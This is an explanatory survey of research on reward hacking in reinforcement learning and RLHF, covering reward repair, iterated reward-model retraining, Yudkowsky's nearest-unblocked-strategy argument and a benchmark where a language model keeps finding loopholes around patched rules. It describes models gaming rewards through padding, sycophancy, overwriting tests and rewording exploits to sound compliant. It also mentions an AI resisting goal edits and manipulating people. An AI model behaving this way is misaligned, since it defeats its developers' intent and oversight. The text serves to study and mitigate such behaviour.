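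A computer generated the comparisons by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward, so they usually favored the better run but were sometimes wrong. There are many comparisons because each run of one policy is paired with each run of the other. In the traffic task, 19 runs of each policy yield 361 pairs, but these pairs share runs and so carry less information than 361 independent pairs would.

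One baseline was ordinary RLHF, which learned a reward from scratch. Another was Residual Reward Modeling, by Cao and colleagues, which also adds a learned correction to a written reward. It trains the correction with the plain preference loss on pairs of runs from the current policy, choosing the pairs on which several copies of the correction disagree most. Other baselines learned a reward or a correction while penalising the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

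The last baseline collected no comparisons and trained on the written reward under such a penalty. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that this kind of penalty can provably increase the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty's form and strength, an advantage they did not give PBRR. But a penalty for departing from a mediocre policy either keeps the new policy mediocre or, if the developer loosens it, allows the exploit again.

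After two rounds, PBRR did better than every rival in three of the four tasks and matched ordinary RLHF in the fourth, traffic. Two rounds meant 722 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every rival in all four tasks, and its policies were always better than the reference policy. Fresh policies trained on the repaired rewards for traffic, insulin and the pandemic came close to the best achievable performance.

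The first results came from three repetitions of each experiment, which is few for reinforcement learning. Later results came from nine, mostly with fewer rounds. PBRR was significantly better than each competing method at some point in every task except traffic, and no competing method was significantly better than PBRR at any point once the comparisons had begun.

The rival methods failed on the tomato task for different reasons. After 1,800 comparisons, ordinary RLHF had learned that visiting tomatoes is good, because runs with more visits had always won the comparisons. It had not learned that the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, so its policy stayed on one tomato for the rest of the run. Residual Reward Modeling began with a policy that headed straight for the sprinkler. Among its runs, those that passed more tomatoes on the way won, so the method raised the value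 of that part of the grid and never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere.

### What each part contributes

Replacing PBRR's loss with the plain preference loss made PBRR less stable and lowered its performance in all four tasks. On the tomato grid, the corrected reward then overvalued the three tomatoes that the reference policy visits, and the policy stopped exploring, much as in the boat example. Removing only one of the two extra terms hurt results in just two tasks. Removing the second term hurt more in the pandemic task, while removing the third hurt more in the insulin task.

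The loss alone was not enough. Methods based on Residual Reward Modeling still needed more comparisons than PBRR when they used the same loss, in every task except traffic. Adding pairs of runs from the same policy mostly made PBRR worse, though it eventually helped in the pandemic task.

The quality of the reference policy mattered very little. PBRR performed about as well when the reference was an untrained network acting at random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy is useful if it visits situations that the exploiting policy doesn't, whether or not it handles them well. But the written reward has to contain some information. When they replaced it with a random network in the tomato task, PBRR failed to reach near-best performance. PBRR still worked when the written reward underrated good behaviour, although it needed more comparisons on the tomato grid.

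When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward still had a loophole that took more optimisation to reach, which limits how far the repaired rewards should be trusted. That repair was sound only for roughly the amount of training used to make it, a problem similar to the one Booth and colleagues found with hand-made rewards.

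### The regret bound

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee about regret, which measures how far, on average, the two policies in each round fall short of the best possible policy. Regret adds up over rounds, so if a method never improves, its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$.

The theorem makes four assumptions. The true score of a run is a weighted sum of $m$ known features of the run, people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the weights have a total size of at most a known $W$, and the features of at most a known $B$. If the designer also knows how the environment responds to each action, then with high probability

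$$\mathrm{Regret}_T \le \tilde{O}\left(C_1\left(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \kappa\sqrt{m} + BW\sqrt{m}\right)\sqrt{Tm}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the estimate, and $\kappa$ is large when the possible scores are so far apart that one side nearly always wins, since such comparisons give little information about the size of the gap. The bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles it and halves the bound on the average shortfall per round. A second version covers unknown environments with a limited number of states and actions. Both match, up to constants, what earlier work proved for learning a reward from scratch, so the theory doesn't show that starting from a written reward saves comparisons.

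The constant $C_1$ is part of a safeguard. In each round, the algorithm checks whether comparing the current policy with the reference policy would be nearly as informative as the most informative comparison. If it would not be, or if the evidence has ruled out either policy as the best one, the algorithm uses the most informative pair instead. The proof depends on this safeguard, but the experiments on the four tasks left it out because nobody knows how to compute the most informative pair when the reward is a neural network. The regret bound therefore doesn't apply to the version tested.

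In tests on three tiny random problems with six states each, the full algorithm's regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, as the theorem predicts. The tests had to use much narrower margins of uncertainty than the proof requires, because the algorithm never rules out any policy when the margins are too wide.

Another theorem, for the version without the safeguard, guarantees that a policy that has stopped changing between rounds is at least as good as the reference policy. It requires the corrected reward to agree with every label, and the labels to contain no errors, cover every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and reflect how far each run's choices were from the best ones. The experiments don't meet these conditions either, because they used a sample of runs and noisy labels based on total reward. The guarantee also means little if the reference policy is poor, and almost nothing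 if that policy acts at random.

### From control tasks to language models

PBRR has been tested only on control tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated all the labels in those tests because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. Laidlaw's penalty was tested on RLHF, as one of five environments, but PBRR has not been.

A language-model version would first need a reward worth correcting. This could be an existing reward model, a rubric or a set of rules, any of which contains far more information than a random network. It need not be a hand-written formula, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes is hard to produce for language models. The correction $g$ could be a second network that adjusts the reward's scores. The task would be easier in one respect, because a reward model scores a whole answer at once and the correction could do the same, whereas a single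 label on a 300-step traffic run doesn't show which steps were at fault.

The fault would also have to be simple enough to learn from the available comparisons. Padding looks like a good candidate for PBRR. Sycophancy would be harder, and Fein and colleagues couldn't remove it without doing other harm. A neural network can represent a rule that penalises only misplaced agreement, but to learn that rule, $g$ would need comparisons from conversations where the user is right and from others where the user is wrong.

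The model from before reinforcement learning is an obvious choice of reference policy. A random policy worked in the control tasks but probably wouldn't work here. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, and evaluators would reliably prefer either a padded or a concise answer to gibberish, so the comparison would never expose the padding.

The most doubtful condition concerns the labellers. PBRR's simulated labels contain random errors but no bias, because they come from the true reward. Performance on the tomato task fell when the researchers made the labels noisier, so that a label with a 90% chance of being right had only a 75% chance. Bias would be worse, because if a labeller and the reward model both prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the pair goes into $D^+$, and the second term of the loss keeps that preference from being corrected. PBRR can repair only faults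 that its labellers recognise, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that they won't always recognise flattery.

PBRR also trains a new policy in every round, which is quick in the tomato gridworld but slow with a large language model. A developer who already works in rounds would do much of this training anyway.

A small-scale trial seems feasible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides two open environments that induce reward hacking in Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that check its code. In the other, it earns part of its reward for being sycophantic in medical conversations. The coding environment would suit simulated labels, because an experimenter can check whether the model tampered with the tests. The medical environment would better test PBRR with human labellers, because some of them might prefer the sycophantic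 answers.

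## Does retraining the reward model round after round close the gap?

PBRR keeps a written reward and learns a correction to it. Developers of language models seldom have a written reward worth keeping, so they usually retrain the reward model in rounds. In each round, they fit a new reward model to comparisons of the latest policy's answers, then train a new policy against that model. Researchers call this iterated or online RLHF. It is older than most of the repairs described so far, and it doesn't require anyone to know what has gone wrong.

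### Why fresh comparisons help

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. The first comparisons use answers from the starting model, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that these mostly earn low scores. The reward model is therefore trained on few excellent answers and is less accurate at the top of its range, which is where reinforcement learning pushes the policy.

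*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose such a model adds half a point per apology. If no answer in the first batch has more than one apology, and the apologies mostly occur in good replies to complaints, this rule fits the data well. A policy can then gain three points by apologising six times, and the batch has no examples that show this score is wrong.

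Now the developer shows labellers an answer with six apologies next to an equally good one without any, and they pick the one without. The old reward model gave that choice only a 4.7% chance, so refitting strongly lowers the score of repeated apologies. Nobody had to name the fault or build matched pairs for it, because training the policy had already exposed the loophole and labellers only had to reject the resulting answer.

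The new reward model will have its own faults in answers that neither batch contains. The next policy may exploit one of them, and then the developer runs another round.

### Three early versions

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time. While an agent practised an Atari game or a simulated robotics task, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from their choices.

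The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A program had chosen between the clips using the game's true score, so the labels were correct and the problem came from collecting them too early.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead sent labellers a large batch of paired summaries of Reddit posts, retrained on all the comparisons collected so far, and repeated. The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the people who wrote the posts. When the team optimised hard against one of their earlier reward models, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

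In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained the reward model in rounds because its high scores were unreliable. They had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

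Their best evidence is a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies trained only for helpfulness. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the early models. The other used the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each of answers from the early models, answers selected as the highest-scoring of several, and answers from the policies of later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain came from which answers people had compared rather than how many.

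The gap didn't close, however. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still didn't match the reward models' predictions. The comparisons also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between early answers, but only 67% of choices between answers from later rounds.

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, examined the cycle more systematically. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with seven billion in place of the labellers. Each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The team then trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds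 and repeated most configurations eight times with different random seeds.

The KL penalty was very small, at $\beta = 0.0001$. A policy 200 nats from its starting model (nats are the units of KL distance with natural logarithms) loses only 0.02 points of reward. For a 256-token answer, the longest allowed, that distance means each token is on average about 2.2 times as likely as it was under the starting model. Such a weak penalty makes overoptimisation easy to observe, but many developers would restrain their policies more.

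The researchers varied which comparisons to keep, how to combine the reward models from different rounds, and where to restart the policy.

| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool every round | Highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Comparisons | Sample equally from every round, keeping the total fixed | Much better than one round, slightly better than the newest data alone |
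| Comparisons | Keep only the newest round | Much better than one round |
| Reward model | Use only the newest | About as good as the combinations at 70 million parameters |
| Reward model | Average the scores from all rounds | Near the pooled-data result by round four at 160 million parameters |
| Reward model | Take the lowest score from any round | Near the pooled-data result by round four at 160 million parameters |
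| Reward model | Average the networks' weights | No clear gain overall at 70 million parameters |
| Policy | Restart from the original model | Most robust |
| Policy | Start part of the way towards the last policy | Improved on average, but badly overoptimised runs didn't recover |
| Policy | Continue from the last policy | Failed to recover after the second round |

In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the original model collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model still had positive scores at that distance, whichever comparisons the team had kept. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every option.

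Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The distributions diverged again at large KL distances in every round, even when the averages were close. This measure can miss disagreement, because two reward models that ranked answers in exactly opposite orders could still have the same distribution of scores.

### Why pooling won and the gains ran out

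Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the other two data options gave it 1,000. Wolf and colleagues attribute pooling's advantage to the extra data, since Gao and colleagues had found that more data reduces overoptimisation. But training on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than training on the first 1,000, so it also matters which policy wrote the answers. Bai's results with equal-sized datasets suggest the same.

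Old comparisons probably also help because the policy restarts from the original model each round. As it trains toward higher scores, it again produces the kinds of answers that earlier rounds covered, and a reward model trained only on the latest answers may score them wrongly.

The gains shrink once the reward model ranks most of the policy's answers as the gold model would, because new comparisons then mostly confirm what it has already learned. They don't cover the answers that the next policy will write after another 6,000 steps, so some overoptimisation keeps coming back. A 70-million-parameter network may also be unable to imitate one a hundred times its size, however many comparisons it gets.

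Policies that continued from an exploited predecessor had a different problem. Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy, meaning that the policy concentrates on fewer and fewer answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy produces. If it writes an honest answer once in a million attempts, a better reward model makes little difference, because training will hardly ever have one to reward. The average gold score of these policies stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the last round was the best for every method. Christiano and colleagues had a similar worry, so they trained their Atari reward models for 200 passes over the first clips before any reinforcement learning, to make it less likely that an agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy.

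A policy with little variety also produces poor data. If 99% of its answers contain an exploit, only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs will contain one answer with the exploit and one without. In the other pairs, both answers or neither contain it, so the labels provide almost no evidence about whether the exploit is bad. At 50%, about 500 pairs would be informative. Wolf and colleagues drew both answers from the latest policy, so low variety could have slowed their repair. Stiennon's mixture of sources and PBRR's comparisons with a reference policy would both avoid the problem.

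Restarting discards the real improvements of earlier rounds along with the exploits. Starting from a point between the initial policy and the last one was meant to keep some of those improvements. This worked better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match restarting after more rounds.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of models that influence the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Reward models have a similar influence, because the policy trained on one reward model writes the answers that labellers compare to train the next one.

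Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using it. Repeated retraining fits each model to the data produced by the last:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

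$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta_\ell}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ sets a minimum on how sharply the loss rises around its lowest point, and $\beta_\ell$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change (the paper uses $\beta$ for this, but here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty). Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta_\ell/\gamma$. The condition keeps this factor below 1, so the distance shrinks.

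A simple case has a reward model with one parameter, $\theta$, the points it awards for every extra hundred words. When answers are short, a hundred more words are worth one point to readers. The more the reward model pays for length, the longer the answers get and the less the next hundred words are worth, so their value falls to $1 - k\theta$. Retraining sets $\theta$ to the value measured in the latest answers. If the loss is half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta_\ell$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon = k$, so the condition is $k < 1$. Starting from $\theta = 0$:

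| Round | $k = 0.5$, newest data | $k = 1.2$, newest data | $k = 1.2$, all data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stable value | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The overcorrections halve each time when $k = 0.5$ but grow when $k = 1.2$, in which case the developer alternates between a reward model that rewards length too much and one that penalizes it. Pooling the data stabilizes even this case, because each new batch moves the average less than the one before. This suggests another reason pooling might have worked so well in the simulation, though it doesn't prove anything about language models.

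More general theory supports a similar conclusion. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo analysed "no-regret" methods, which over many rounds do nearly as well as the best fixed model would have on the same data. They showed that a random choice among all the models such a method produces is approximately stable, however strongly the data react to the deployed model. Fitting to all past data is a no-regret method for losses like the one in the example.

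Stability means only that a reward model predicts labellers' choices between answers from the policy trained on it as well as possible. If every answer contains the same flattery, labellers choose based on other differences, and a reward model can predict those choices perfectly while still rewarding flattery. Retraining would then produce the same reward model and the same flattering policy.

A stable model may not even be the best predictor. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias away from even odds grows with the predicted bias. If the coin's own bias is 0.2 and a quarter of the prediction is added to it, retraining settles on a prediction of 0.267, with an average squared error of 0.179. Predicting 0.4 gives the lowest error, 0.170, because it makes the coin more predictable. The equivalent for a reward model would be to steer the policy towards answers that are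 easy to judge, which a developer is unlikely to want.

Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to their own setting and conclude that language models generally don't meet the condition, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the policy. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward model rates A 0.001 points below B. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$, A's probability is 49.75%, and it rises to 50.25% if retraining puts A 0.001 points ahead. With the simulation's $\beta = 0.0001$, the same change raises A's probability from 0.005% to 99.995%. Real policies change less, because training for a limited number of steps doesn't reach the exact solution. Since a stronger KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to small reward changes, it may help retraining converge, even though it repairs nothing by itself.

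In the extreme case, the data change abruptly when the model changes, and retraining may have no stable point to converge to. Perdomo and colleagues describe a task where the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

The Bradley-Terry loss also lacks the required curvature, because it depends only on differences between scores and doesn't change when all scores rise by the same amount. And the theory requires the same reward model to produce the same data whenever the developer uses it. Restarting from the original policy each round roughly satisfies this, but continuing from the previous round's policy doesn't, because the data then also depends on earlier rounds.

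Failing these conditions removes the guarantee without ruling out convergence. Wolf's gap did shrink, after all.

### Labellers, larger models and changing goals

In the simulation, the gold model both labels the answers and measures whether the policy has improved. Retraining can therefore seem to improve the policy on the true reward when it only raises the gold model's scores. If the gold model gave high scores to confident nonsense, a policy that learned to write it would count as a success.

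An early summarisation project shows how this can happen with people. According to Stiennon and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues collected feedback throughout training, so the labels covered the policy's latest summaries. The policy still ended up mostly copying sentences from the source text. Labellers liked these summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. More rounds of the same feedback would have reinforced the copying.

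Stiennon's team changed the labelling as well as the schedule, giving labellers detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and sending regular feedback on their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Bai and colleagues had trouble with their instructions too. To probe their models for weaknesses, they asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers. From the resulting data, the policy learned what to avoid but little about how to handle a sensitive request well. Many early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer instead. New comparisons collected under the old instructions would have had the same gap.

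The effect of model size is less clear. Wolf and colleagues defend their small policy by noting that Gao and colleagues found policy size didn't change the shape of the overoptimisation curve. Fresh data also helped in Bai's experiments, which used models more than 100 times the size of Wolf's policy. But neither result settles whether labellers can keep up as answers improve, and a gold model that labels every pair with the same competence can't test that.

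The gold model's standards also never change. Suppose labellers prefer the longer answer in every comparison for three rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. The developer then decides that answers should be brief, and in a fourth round of the same size labellers always prefer the shorter one. A reward model that can respond only to length, fitted to the pooled data, would still give the longer answer a 75% chance of being preferred, which is a reward lead of 1.1 points. Pooling did best in the simulation, but here the developer would have to relabel or discard the old comparisons.

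### Updating both models together

Several recent methods update the reward model while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did, but few ask people for new comparisons. *Cooper* (2025) combines written rules with a reward model that compares each answer with a reference answer, and reports that updating this model during training counters reward hacking. An automated procedure that relies on another language model produces the reward model's training data. In *SPARK* (2025), a single model is both policy and reward model, and it practises judging its own answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. The paper describes a positive feedback loop in which judgement and reasoning improve each other.

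A loop like that can also amplify mistakes. The checked solutions limit this, but open-ended conversation has no equivalent. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the two models and uses the policy's own updates as feedback for the reward model. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's latest answers, but if an update moved the policy towards an exploit, the feedback might teach the reward model to favor it.

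In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that human preference data remain necessary. They cite a system called URPO as evidence that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator.

Updating the reward model on a corrupted signal may even be worse than not updating it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. The researchers froze the reward model after early training because they argue that it would have learned the bonus if they had kept training it. But in one run the policy exploited the frozen model's errors, and its true performance collapsed.

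The most direct recent test on a larger language model is discouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to act as a counsellor, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The team also retrained the reward model on bad habits that an automated search had found during training, but this didn't prevent reward hacking.

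This remedy was narrower than repeated rounds of human comparisons because it covered only habits the search had already found. Baldo and colleagues got better results by adding written penalties during policy training, whether they used the original reward model or the retrained one.

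## Do successive patches converge, or does the exploit move?

A developer who notices an unwanted behaviour can describe it in a sentence, penalise it and continue training, much as Baldo and colleagues did with their counsellor. But the rest of the specification is unchanged, so the policy may learn another unwanted behaviour that needs its own penalty. Some researchers expect this cycle to continue for as long as the policy keeps improving, while others think it can end.

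### Forbidding one route at a time

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it gains the option of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it plans to research one that isn't listed. When they penalise administering any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin to willing customers.

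After a penalty for advertising, the AI goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. But it keeps getting more capable, until the programmers can no longer edit its goal against its will. It then finds that it could alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

In symbols, $U_i$ is the goal in round $i$, and $P_i$ is the penalty that the programmers add after seeing the best plan under that goal:

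$$U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x)$$

A penalty added to block an exploit is large for the plans the programmers had in mind and zero for everything else. The new best plan is usually similar to the old one, because whatever made the old plan score well is still rewarded as much as before. Suppose the forbidden plan scores 10, a close variant scores 9.9 and the behaviour the programmers want scores 6. A penalty of 100 lowers the forbidden plan's score to −90, which leaves the variant with the highest score, and a larger penalty would not change that.

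The exact solution to the RLHF objective has this property too, because lowering one answer's score doesn't change the relative odds of the others. If the variant and the intended answer start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the variant becomes 49 times as likely as the intended answer with or without the patch.

Yudkowsky expects the exploit to move after a patch only when the AI is searching for whatever satisfies its goal, in a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives. In noughts and crosses, designers who penalise a program for playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre. Chess is too complicated for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep correcting how it evaluates positions. Open-ended conversation has too many possible answers to check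 and no exact definition of a good one.

A commenter named Paul replied below the article that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise an objective while excluding a list of bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed". He expected researchers to work on other designs. The disagreement was partly about whether advanced AI systems would search for a maximum at all. RLHF does so only in part. The policy starts from human writing and the KL penalty limits how far it moves, but training still pushes it towards the highest score available. Developers do add lists of penalties, on top of a reward model that is already a proxy.

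### How a series of patches could end

A series of patches must end if the specification has a finite number of loopholes and each patch closes one without opening any. But it can end in a reasonable time only if each patch covers a great many exploits. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{1203}$ different answers of 256 tokens, so patching one answer at a time would make almost no progress.

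The number of patches needed also depends on how many loopholes the patches create. Suppose a specification starts with 20 loopholes, and each patch closes one but opens $m$ new ones on average. If $m$ is below 1, the developer can expect to write $20/(1-m)$ patches, which is 40 for $m = 0.5$ and 200 for $m = 0.9$. If $m$ is 1 or more, the expected number of patches is infinite.

An old example suggests that $m$ can be above 1. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame in which every fleet had to keep a share of its tonnage behind the lines as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleets used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that swapping took longer. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, and one of the new ones favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged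 so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

A reader quoted Lenat's account in reply to *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong that argues for a way to avoid patching each case separately. In the post, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and so on through every colour. The robot could instead treat the patches as examples and learn the rule behind them, which is not to break vases.

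Patches that a network learns from examples do sometimes generalise in this way. Bukharin's attacker, which searched for answers that fool a reward model, could find no more after two rounds of retraining. Another commenter suggests that this happens because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But a reply points out that the simplest rule isn't always the right one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the data more simply than any description of what they want. The post also raises the worry that the AI might learn to manipulate people.

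Yudkowsky responds to the vases by arguing that some categories seem simple to people only because their minds handle most of the complexity. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated. If "answers that don't serve the user" is a category like that, a few hundred labelled examples will leave parts of it uncovered, and a more capable policy could find those parts. He concludes that an AI should choose from a set of approved strategies rather than from everything nobody has yet forbidden.

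### A growing rulebook

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied the cycle of exploit and patch experimentally in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, as they stood before authorities closed loopholes that people had found. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 set those synthetic cases in invented worlds.

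Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the regulation, the scoring rubric and all the patches so far, and writes several plans in ordinary prose.
2. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a list that the policy can't see, works out the consequences and scores them.
3. Plans that break a patch earn nothing. The others earn more the higher they rank in their group, plus an extra half point for beating the best score so far.
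4. Every successful exploit becomes a written patch, which joins the list for the next round.

The policy is prompted to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes. In ten-round runs on the real regulations, it found strategies matching 61.25% of the amendments that the authorities later made, and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one amendment. Gemini also judged whether strategies matched amendments, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 test pairs.

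The policy would have found many of the loopholes behind the 61% without any training. The same number of plans from the untrained model, with no patches, matched 53.75% of the amendments. The loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have read about them. In the invented worlds, where it couldn't have, the untrained model found 60.60% of the planted loopholes and the trained one found 52.10%. Liu and colleagues point out that each of these cases is built around a single planted loophole, so the policy has little left to look for once it has found that one.

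Training made more difference once patches had accumulated. An untrained model given the growing list of patches matched only 42.81% of the real amendments. The trained policy also had such a list but kept finding ways around the patches.

Larger penalties did not stop the policy from finding loopholes. The rubrics already deducted points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and repeated the training on every real regulation. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many the policy eventually found. Even with deductions at 20 times their original size, the policy recovered most of the historical loopholes.

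There is a simple explanation for this. A plan that never leads to a suspension loses nothing, whether a suspension costs 100 points or 2,000. Larger deductions discourage risky exploits and make those that keep to the letter of the rules relatively more attractive. (The next section looks at penalties in coding tasks, where a program can often check whether an exploit has occurred.)

A KL penalty didn't help much either. On three of the regulations, the policy matched an average of 70% of the amendments without a KL penalty and 67% to 73% with one, depending on its strength. Making the policy's sampling less random helped most, reducing the average to 57%, but it would also make it harder for the policy to discover good plans.

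### A hundred rounds

To see whether the process settles, the researchers extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the highest score | Pass rate in the last round | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
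| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |

Three of the five runs peaked within the first 12 rounds, and the other two peaked at rounds 36 and 50. Scores then declined, but the policies kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploits and patches keep changing in response to each other without reaching a stable state.

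Liu and colleagues' table can also be read more hopefully. The later exploits scored less, and in four of the five runs the pass rate ended at zero, which seems to mean that no plan in the last round got past the patches. Exploits that keep shrinking until none gets through would meet one of the two conditions for convergence. The other is that the true reward levels off near its best value, but the study didn't measure how well the patched rules served their purpose, so a rulebook with 58 amendments that rejects every plan may have blocked legitimate plans too.

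The patches kept failing, often because they described how an exploit looked instead of why it earned reward. The policy could then obey the wording and keep the exploit. In the credit card and drug patent runs, later plans used the same scheme in language that sounded more compliant. As a hypothetical example, a patch that limits bonuses to one per card wouldn't stop someone from holding ten cards.

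The design of the experiment made this likely. The scoring rubric never changed, so in the airline case every dollar saved still earned a point in round 100. The patches could only rule out particular ways of collecting those points. This closely matches Yudkowsky's scenario of a fixed goal and a growing list of exceptions. The experiment shows what happens when patches leave the source of the reward alone, but it provides little evidence about what happens when developers change what the reward measures.

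Something similar happens to real regulations. In the drug patent case, the policy's first exploit led to a patch that matched a 2003 US law, which stopped branded drug makers from imposing repeated 30-month delays on a generic competitor. The next patches matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision about paying competitors to stay off the market. Later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026, including one against switching patients to a slightly altered drug. This history may have been in the model's training data, and Liu and colleagues describe the matching order as only a tendency. Still, people produced the original sequence over many years without reinforcement learning.

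Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of what would happen in the world. The simulator simplifies how institutions work, and the known amendments don't cover every possible loophole. Liu and colleagues tested only open models, and none of their defences involved expert review or formal checking of the rules.

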